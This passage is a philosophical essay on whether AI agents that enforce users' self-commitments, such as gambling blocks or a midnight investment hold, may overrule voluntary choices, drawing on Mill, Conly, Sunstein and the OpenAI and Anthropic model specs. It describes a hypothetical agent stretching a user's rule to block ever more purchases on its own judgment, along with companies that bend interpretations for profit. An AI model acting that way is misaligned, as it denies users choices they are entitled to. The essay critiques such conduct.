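Many British banks will block a customer's gambling payments if she asks. As Gamstop explains, the bank declines any card payment to a merchant with a gambling category code, so a payment to a casino with the wrong code still goes through. When the customer turns the block off, most banks wait 48 or 72 hours before allowing gambling payments again.

An AI agent could recognize the miscoded casino from its website. But an agent that understands what a payment is for also has to make decisions that the block doesn't require. It may have to decide whether the trigger has occurred, which is easy if the trigger is midnight. But if the user wrote "when I'm not myself", the agent has to diagnose her, and it is prone to the same errors as detectors of mania. It may also have to decide whether the rule covers a case she didn't think of, and whether she has changed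 her mind or is only giving in.

An agent that interprets her rule broadly can gradually turn it into a different one. Suppose she told the agent in January, "Don't let me gamble." In February it blocks a payment to an online casino, as she wanted. In March it blocks a bet on an election, which most people would still call gambling. In April it blocks a purchase of cryptocurrency because the price is volatile, and in May it blocks shares in a friend's company because most new companies fail. In June it blocks a nonrefundable vacation because her job looks uncertain and she would be betting on keeping it. Each case resembles the one before, but by June the agent is blocking whatever it considers reckless and citing her January instruction as its authority, which is hard paternalism if she is choosing voluntarily.

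One way to catch this is to ask whether the agent would give exactly the same reasons for the block if she had never made the rule. If it would, for example because it thinks the vacation is a bad risk for someone in her position, then it isn't basing the block on her rule. Another way is to compare how broadly it reads restrictions and exceptions. An agent that stretches "gambling" to include a vacation, but refuses to count a dentist's bill as a medical emergency, is following its own preference for caution.

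The safer policy is to apply the restriction only to cases that her words clearly cover. This leaves her exposed to temptations the wording doesn't cover, even though she made the rule because she doesn't trust her judgment in certain moods. She may lose money that a broader reading would have saved. But she can widen the rule the next day, whereas she can't get back tonight's decision once the agent has wrongly taken it from her. The agent can also still warn her about a payment outside the rule, as it could with any user.

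A narrow reading can also do harm if it means enforcing a commitment's wording after it no longer serves its purpose. Some clients in John's study had locked their savings until they reached a target, then stopped depositing, and their money stayed locked. A sensible enforcer would have some way to release the money, as the first Philippine bank did for emergencies.

A waiting period can also spare the enforcer from judging whether a change of mind is genuine. The Code of Virginia's *Voluntary enrollment and removal* (2020) lets anyone on the state's list apply to leave it, but requires the police to wait 21 days after receiving the application before removing her. They don't ask whether she has recovered or why she wants a gun, and they remove her after the wait if she still wants to leave.

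### Who gains from the restraint

The company that runs the agent may have its own reasons to favor one interpretation of a commitment. An investment platform that earns a commission on each trade loses money whenever its agent holds back a trade. A bank may gain from keeping a customer's savings locked. When clients in John's study abandoned their locked accounts, the bank could eventually take all their money in dormancy fees. John directed the penalties from the other account to charity because many people distrusted banks and would have doubted that the product was for their benefit if the bank kept the money.

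A subscription business may favor restraints mild enough to keep people coming back. 9to5Mac (2025) reports that OpenAI measures success by return visits rather than session length. By that measure, suggesting a break does the company little harm and may help it, while a user who locks herself out for a month counts as a loss. The dashboard where Claude's users set quiet hours also recommends more of Claude's features. Engadget's reviewer found these tips useful, and they don't prove a bad motive, but a company that sells an assistant isn't the obvious choice to protect its users' time away from it.

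Gransche's worry about drilling consumers is more serious when the enforcer can also interpret the commitment, because a commercial preference could influence thousands of small interpretations that each look reasonable. Sweden avoids part of the problem by having a government authority run the gambling register independently of the operators. An AI company could at least give up any income from money its agent holds, and let an outside auditor compare how often the agent holds payments to the company's rivals with how often it holds payments to the company itself.

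### A clause for the transfer

The midnight rule can now be written out in full. Suppose that the user gave her agent this instruction last month:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | I order a payment between midnight and 6 a.m. |
| Scope | The payment buys an investment and comes to more than $5,000, alone or together with others I order that night. If you are unsure whether this rule covers a payment, it doesn't. |
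| Waiting period | Hold the payment until noon, whatever I say before then. Then ask me once whether I still want it, and do what I answer. Don't contact anyone, and don't try to stop me from paying another way. |
| Expiry | This rule ends after six months unless I renew it during the day. |
| Revocation | I can cancel this rule between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., for any reason. The cancellation takes effect 48 hours later. Then delete the rule, and don't use it as evidence about me. |

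Adding up the night's payments stops her from getting around the limit by sending eight payments of $4,900. Ashraf and colleagues noticed a similar loophole, in which a client could borrow the last part of her savings target for five minutes to unlock her savings. There is no fine, so she can't end up paying a penalty and getting nothing for it, as John's clients did. She can still send the money from another app, as many Swedish gamblers in effect do, but that takes effort and leaves the final decision to her.

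The 48-hour delay copies the one British banks use. Virginia's three weeks would be excessive here, because this rule only postpones a purchase until lunchtime, whereas a gun can cause a death. The deletion copies Virginia, where the police must destroy their records of anyone who leaves the list. As for expiry, Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK* reports that Gamstop added automatic renewal for five-year exclusions in late 2024. Automatic renewal may suit someone recovering from an addiction who has asked for it, but if the bank agent's user says nothing after six months, she may only have forgotten the rule.

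Two events she didn't foresee test the wording. In the first, she is on a work trip to Tokyo and orders the investment in the afternoon, when it is 2 a.m. at home in New York. The rule doesn't specify which clock counts. The agent can confirm her location from her phone, so it doesn't have to take her word for it. Since it is unclear whether the rule applies, the agent should send the money. She agreed to a rule about the time, not to an assessment of how tired she is. The agent therefore shouldn't stretch the rule to cover her afternoon because she is jet-lagged and tiredness was what worried her about the night, even if that reasoning could be right about her psychology. The same gap leaves her without protection at 2 a.m. in Tokyo, so the agent should ask her the next day which clock she meant.

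In the second, she is at home at 2 a.m. when her cousin messages to ask for a $40,000 loan to open a restaurant, and she tells the agent to send it. The rule was meant to catch late, generous, risky decisions like this one, and she could lose all the money. But a loan to a cousin isn't clearly an investment, and she may have left family out of the rule on purpose. The agent should remind her of the rule and ask whether she wants to apply it here. If she says no, the agent should send the money unless it has separate evidence that her choice isn't voluntary enough. In the morning it can ask whether she wants the rule to cover loans in future.

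## Whether an AI that knows better may overrule a voluntary choice

When, at 2 a.m., the user wants to lend her cousin $40,000, her midnight rule doesn't clearly apply, and the agent should send the money if her choice is voluntary enough. Even if the agent can predict fairly reliably that the cousin will never repay her and that she will regret the loan, stopping her would be hard paternalism, because she knows the risk and hasn't agreed to be stopped.

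Developers need to appeal to soft paternalism, hypothetical consent or prior consent only if hard paternalism is wrong. Some philosophers think hard paternalism is sometimes right, and the best-known argument against it depends on a claim about what outsiders can know. AI may make that claim false.

### Mill on who knows best

Mill held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force her to do something. In his 1972 article, Dworkin sets out Mill's reasoning in five steps:

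1. Restraint is an evil, so anyone who proposes it has to justify it.
2. The conduct in question affects only the person herself, so protecting other people can't be the justification.
3. That leaves her own good as the only possible justification.
4. Compulsion either can't advance her good or does more harm than good in the attempt.
5. Her own good is therefore never enough to justify compulsion.

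The argument depends mostly on step 4. Mill supports it by claiming that outsiders know less about a person's feelings and circumstances than she does, and care less about her. When they interfere, they rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or may be true of most people but not of her.

Critics have long attacked this step. Dworkin quotes the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who saw no proof that most adults know their own interests well enough that compulsion could never help them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill assumed everyone had the psychology of a middle-aged man who knows and pursues what he wants. Even Mill made exceptions in his writing on economics, observing that the people who most need education often want it least.

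AI could weaken step 4 much further. An agent with ten years of a user's messages and bank records need not rely on general presumptions. Its record of how she felt after each past loan may be better than her memory. This is still partly speculation, since even digital twins built from two-hour interviews predicted people's choices in money games no better than an average would. But as predictions improve, a developer who relies only on Mill's argument will have less reason to hold back.

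Even an agent that judges better than the person it overrules will often be wrong when they disagree. Suppose she faces 1,000 choices between two options, one of which is better for her. She picks the better one 70% of the time, the agent picks it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree 380 times, and the agent will be right in 240 of those cases and wrong in 140. If it always overrules her, she gets the better option 800 times instead of 700, but more than a third of the overrulings leave her worse off.

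Advice could bring much of the same benefit with fewer of these mistakes. If the agent tells her what it expects and why, she can consider things it doesn't know, such as the fact that this cousin once paid her rent for a year. If she listens and still disagrees, that is some evidence that the agent has missed something. Advice won't help if she never listens, but then a developer would be overruling her for ignoring good advice, and Mill thought ignoring good advice was a lesser evil than letting others run her life.

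Better predictions also don't answer Mill's point about motives. An agent may know more about her than her sister does, but the company that runs it may care more about its commission than about her.

### Mill on choosing for oneself

Dworkin finds it odd that Mill's ban on paternalism has almost no exceptions, since Mill allowed exceptions even to the rules against lying and injustice. Step 4, the claim that compulsion does more harm than good, can support only a presumption against paternalism, because whether it is true depends on the facts of each case. Dworkin concludes that Mill must also have had another argument for the ban.

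In this second argument, being able to choose is good whether or not the person chooses wisely. Mill wrote that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. Anyone who forces another person to do what is good for her denies that she is an independent person with her own life to run.

This argument holds even if the agent knows more than the user. A chess program can find better moves than any human player, but if it moved a player's pieces against her will, she would win more games without being the one who played them. Likewise, if the agent could predict perfectly which loans the user would regret, overruling her would spare her the regrets but still take the decisions away from her.

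This matters more for some decisions than for others, since few people care about choosing their own food preservatives. The argument can also permit some paternalism to protect a person's later choices, as Mill's view of slavery contracts does. But a user who lost $40,000 would still be able to choose, though among fewer options.

### The case for hard paternalism

Arneson argues that the right to run one's own life, like every other right, can sometimes be outweighed. The right against theft covers even a spare shirt button, and the right not to be shot covers even a man who has fallen from a tower and will hit the ground in two seconds, but nobody thinks these rights must be respected in such cases whatever the consequences. Paternalism also comes in degrees, from a seat-belt law to a religious government that dictates how everyone must live. When a person has an enormous amount to lose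 and the interference is slight, Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on her right.

Arneson also thinks Feinberg's position benefits from the view that a person's good is mostly a matter of getting what she wants. On that view, it is easy to believe that her rights should always come first. But if some lives are better for people whether or not they want them, pushing someone away from a terrible life can do her a great deal of good. Arneson even thinks people have a duty not to waste their lives, so Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, would have a duty to himself not to throw his life away for a frivolous reason.

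This is a strong argument against treating autonomy as absolute, but it justifies interference only when the interference is slight and the stakes are huge. Stopping someone from killing himself over a rabbit he couldn't adopt protects his life, although stopping him for good might take a lot of force. Delaying a loan for a few hours is a slight interference, but it does little good if the lender still wants to lend the money at noon. Refusing permanently might save her more, but the agent would then control her savings.

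*Against Autonomy* (Conly, 2013) defends overruling voluntary choices more broadly. Conly argues that people defend free choice because they believe adults are rational, but psychologists have shown that adults often reason badly about how to reach their own goals. Conly also argues that education and taxes help too little. When Conly was writing, about 20% of American adults still smoked, and most of them probably wished they didn't. Conly would ban cigarettes, limit portion sizes in restaurants, make people save more and control how much they can borrow.

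Conly's paternalism is weak as well as hard, because it corrects people's means and leaves their ends alone. Conly can't understand why anyone would collect license plates, but wouldn't stop collectors from spending their money on them. An intervention must also pass four tests:

1. The activity really does conflict with the person's own long-term ends.
2. The measure works.
3. Its benefits are greater than its costs, including the distress it causes.
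4. No other measure has a greater margin of benefits over costs.

New York's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants easily passes Conly's test. A year-long voluntary campaign had failed to reduce their use, but after the ban, the share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to under 2%. Customers lost nothing they cared about, since nobody has a special taste for trans fats. Conly is less sure about a proposal to stop people from buying soda with food stamps, because shoppers might buy soda with cash instead, or switch to orange juice, which has more calories.

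The fourth test differs from Dworkin's rule that the state must use the least restrictive alternative, however expensive. Conly would sometimes prefer a ban to a gentler measure, partly because people may find constant nagging worse than being stopped.

But the cousin's loan probably fails Conly's tests. Helping family may be one of the user's most important ends, even if she never sees the money again. The agent can also ask her in a few seconds, which would burden her far less than refusing.

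Conly would not let the state choose people's spouses or careers, partly because nobody knows enough to do it well. Twelve publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, and a studio noted after Fred Astaire's screen test that he couldn't sing or act. Conly's other reason is that people want to find love and work for themselves, even at the risk of failure. AI might one day know enough, but better predictions would not satisfy people's wish to choose for themselves. Where people have that wish, Conly therefore agrees with Mill that the choice should be left to them, although Conly treats the wish as one consideration among others.

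Conly's argument is also about laws made by an elected government. Conly doesn't want individuals to interfere in one another's lives, and a company that adopts the argument's conclusions hasn't been elected by its users.

### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein, who helped to develop the idea of nudges, wants people to benefit from AI's knowledge while mostly making their own decisions. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "choice engines", which use people's answers about their situation and preferences to recommend what to choose. Their main advantage over ordinary regulation is that they can treat people differently. Calorie labels, for example, seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who lack it. In a large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing a graphic warning on sugary drinks. An engine could show such warnings only to people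 who benefit from them.

Cars are Sunstein's main example. He cites a study in which buyers treated $1.00 of future fuel costs like only 16 to 39 cents of purchase price, although other studies have found that buyers pay close attention to fuel costs. Suppose an efficient car costs $800 more than another model but saves $2,000 in fuel, in today's money. To the buyers in the first study, the saving would feel like $320 to $780, so they would choose the other car and lose $1,200. A choice engine could show them the full cost of each car and mark one as the best for them. It would need to ask what else they care about, because some people have good reasons to want a car that uses more fuel.

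Engines can be more or less paternalistic. A mild one recommends an option and leaves the others easy to choose. A moderate one adds "are you sure you want to?" questions and extra clicks. A highly paternalistic one forbids every option except the one it recommends, or makes the others extremely hard to choose.

Sunstein favors "a high degree of freedom of choice" because people care about different things, a view he repeats in *Liberal AI* (2026). But he treats this freedom as a presumption that can be overcome if people do themselves enough harm. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he accepts some mandates and bans that protect people from their own mistakes, such as seat-belt laws. The law might also keep choice engines from offering options that are clearly worse in every way. Sunstein therefore gives users a great deal of freedom in practice, but not the right that Feinberg wanted.

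He also points out that people sometimes prefer not to choose. If a user asks her agent to pick her pension fund because the subject bores her, the agent respects her autonomy by picking one. Making her study the funds for her own good would be more paternalistic.

Sunstein worries that choice engines may be too crude, may have biases of their own, and may serve their designers' interests. When he asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it produced ten techniques and some remarks about ethics. A company that knows which mistakes a user tends to make can correct them or profit from them.

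### Whether a true belief can be an insult

People often resent paternalism even when it does them no harm. Shiffrin, whose definition includes omissions such as the host not serving dessert, thinks that substituting your own judgment for another person's fails to respect that person as an equal. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong similarly argues that paternalism involves a negative judgment about someone's ability to run her own life, which he thinks is at odds with treating her as a free and equal citizen.

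This objection is less convincing if the negative judgment is true. Suppose the user has lent money to relatives six times, never been repaid, and complained bitterly each time. Predicting that she will regret the seventh loan isn't prejudice. In 2016 Enoch asked how such a belief could be morally objectionable if it is true and the evidence supports it. He rejected the idea that the moral stakes could change what people ought to believe, and concluded that what makes paternalism wrong must be something other than the belief.

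The problem plausibly lies in what the intervener does with the belief. A juror who has seen evidence that the judge excluded may be sure that the defendant is guilty. There may be nothing wrong with her belief, but she must not convict him because of it. Similarly, the agent can predict that the user will regret the loan and tell her so, but it must not use that prediction to overrule her, because the decision is hers. This also explains why it can be wrong for Enoch's daughter to keep salt from him even if she is right about it.

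Conly answers the charge that paternalism is insulting by saying that it isn't disrespectful to estimate people's abilities accurately. Everyone has the same weaknesses, so a law that protects everyone from them doesn't rank anyone below anyone else. This argument works well for the ban on trans fats, which implies nothing about any particular customer.

It works less well for an AI that treats people differently. If an agent lets the user's brother lend $40,000 but stops her from making the same loan, it has judged her a worse decision-maker than him. Sunstein's engines have the same problem, because they help more when they identify who reasons badly, and doing so makes their judgments more personal. Giving people different recommendations may be harmless, but forbidding one person what another is allowed to do is harder to defend to the person restricted.

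### What happens to judgment that people don't use

Mill thought that people's powers of judgment, like their muscles, improve only with use. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* uses this argument against Sunstein. In its example, someone accepts a good engine's advice on every important choice for ten years. She can still reject any recommendation, but may no longer be able to tell when she should. She would also be an easy victim for an engine designed to exploit her.

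Conly expects the opposite. Following Aristotle, she thinks people who make good decisions under guidance become better at making them, and are glad to be spared the dull ones. Several recent studies, including three that the Cosmos Institute cites, bear on this disagreement.

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than students who had practiced without it. The essay leaves out the results for the hint-giving version, which raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm. This suggests that the effect depends on whether students still have to do the thinking.

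Becker and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced software developers working on 246 tasks, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterward still thought it had saved 20%. AI tools have improved enormously since early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant because it suggests that people may not notice how AI affects their work.

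Fernandes and colleagues (2025) found something similar when 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They got about three more right than people normally do, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately.

A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) comes closer to measuring the loss of expert judgment. Doctors at four centers began using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time.

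Evidence about personal decisions is thinner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. Some users seemed to send personal messages written by Claude word for word. Users also rated the riskier conversations more highly, so relying on ratings would encourage a developer to produce more of them.

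None of these studies followed people who let an AI make their personal decisions for years, so nobody knows whether that would damage their judgment, as the Cosmos Institute fears. The mathematics experiment is the best guide for now. An agent that blocks the loan gives the user no practice in deciding, and she never learns how the loan would have turned out. Asking her what she would live on if her cousin didn't repay her makes her think about the risk herself.

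This isn't a reason to make users practice against their will. A developer who withholds a requested answer from an adult because struggling would improve her mind is also being paternalistic. The agent could offer hints and let her decide whether she wants them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 partly because its models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't cover. The new version's five values include human agency and care, and neither, as defined, permits a model to overrule a user because it knows what is better for her. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model supports human agency by making people better at understanding things and at making and carrying out their own decisions. It shows care by considering the situation of everyone its work affects,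 respecting social and professional norms, and being reliable.

The Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, and OpenAI ordinarily treats instructions as the clearest evidence of that intent. It therefore relies mainly on what the user actually asks for now. A new section explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand her preferences. This resembles dispositional consent and is reasonable for filling gaps in an instruction. OpenAI also tells models not to treat a prediction of her decision as a decision, and so rejects hypothetical consent as a reason to overrule her.

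But the Spec also contains safety boundaries that users can't remove. When such a boundary protects only the user, and she is choosing voluntarily, none of the three justifications applies. The word "ordinarily" also leaves room for doubt. Soft paternalism may justify a pause if the user is confused and her instruction is therefore poor evidence of what she wants, but overruling an instruction that is merely unwise would be hard paternalism.

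Difficult examples would help settle this, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once. A useful example would be a calm, well-informed user who wants to do something legal, risky and probably foolish with her own money.

Anthropic addresses that kind of case in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. If someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of her autonomy. In practice this protects users well, but because Claude weighs the two, her welfare can sometimes outweigh her autonomy even when her choice is voluntary. The rule is therefore closer to Arneson's view than to Feinberg's, and it allows hard paternalism in rare cases.

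Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing and to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in their interest. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. This standard appeals to idealized consent, but it is fairly harmless because it affects how Claude helps rather than whether the user gets what she asked for. Claude can also ask her whether she wants to learn.

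Both companies' rules would probably lead an agent to mention the risk of the cousin's loan and then send the money. The companies differ more in how they would explain an exception. OpenAI would have to point to a boundary or to doubt about what the user really intended, while Anthropic could say that her welfare outweighed her autonomy. Anthropic would be franker about overruling her, but its reasoning also makes exceptions easier to find.

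### One friend and a billion users

Many people would forgive a friend for overruling them, for instance by hiding their cigarettes, but a company's position is different. OpenAI says that if it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same would be true if it trained them to decide what is good for each user.

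Unlike many separate friends, a single AI system can make the same mistake about the same people every time. Suppose a billion people each make 20 risky decisions. If friends wrongly overrule 5% of these at random, each person suffers one such mistake on average. Now suppose one AI system decides when to overrule people instead. It treats 98% of people correctly but wrongly overrules the other 2% every time, perhaps because it misunderstands their religious reasons for giving money away. It makes 400 million mistakes, compared with the friends' billion, but they all fall on the same 20 million people, 20 for each person.

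Such mistakes would also be hard to discover. If the system blocks every loan it expects people to regret, the company can check its predictions only on the loans it allowed, and it has no direct evidence that it was right about the others. Friends disagree with one another, so some people go ahead and others learn from the result. An agent that warns people and then lets them decide preserves this evidence, because some will ignore the warning and turn out to be right.

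Users also have less power over a company than over friends, family or elected lawmakers. The user can argue with her sister, who may know things about the family that no record contains, and Conly's lawmakers have to stand for election. A company can change a rule for all its users overnight, and a user who objects may have no better alternative if the other agents use the same model.
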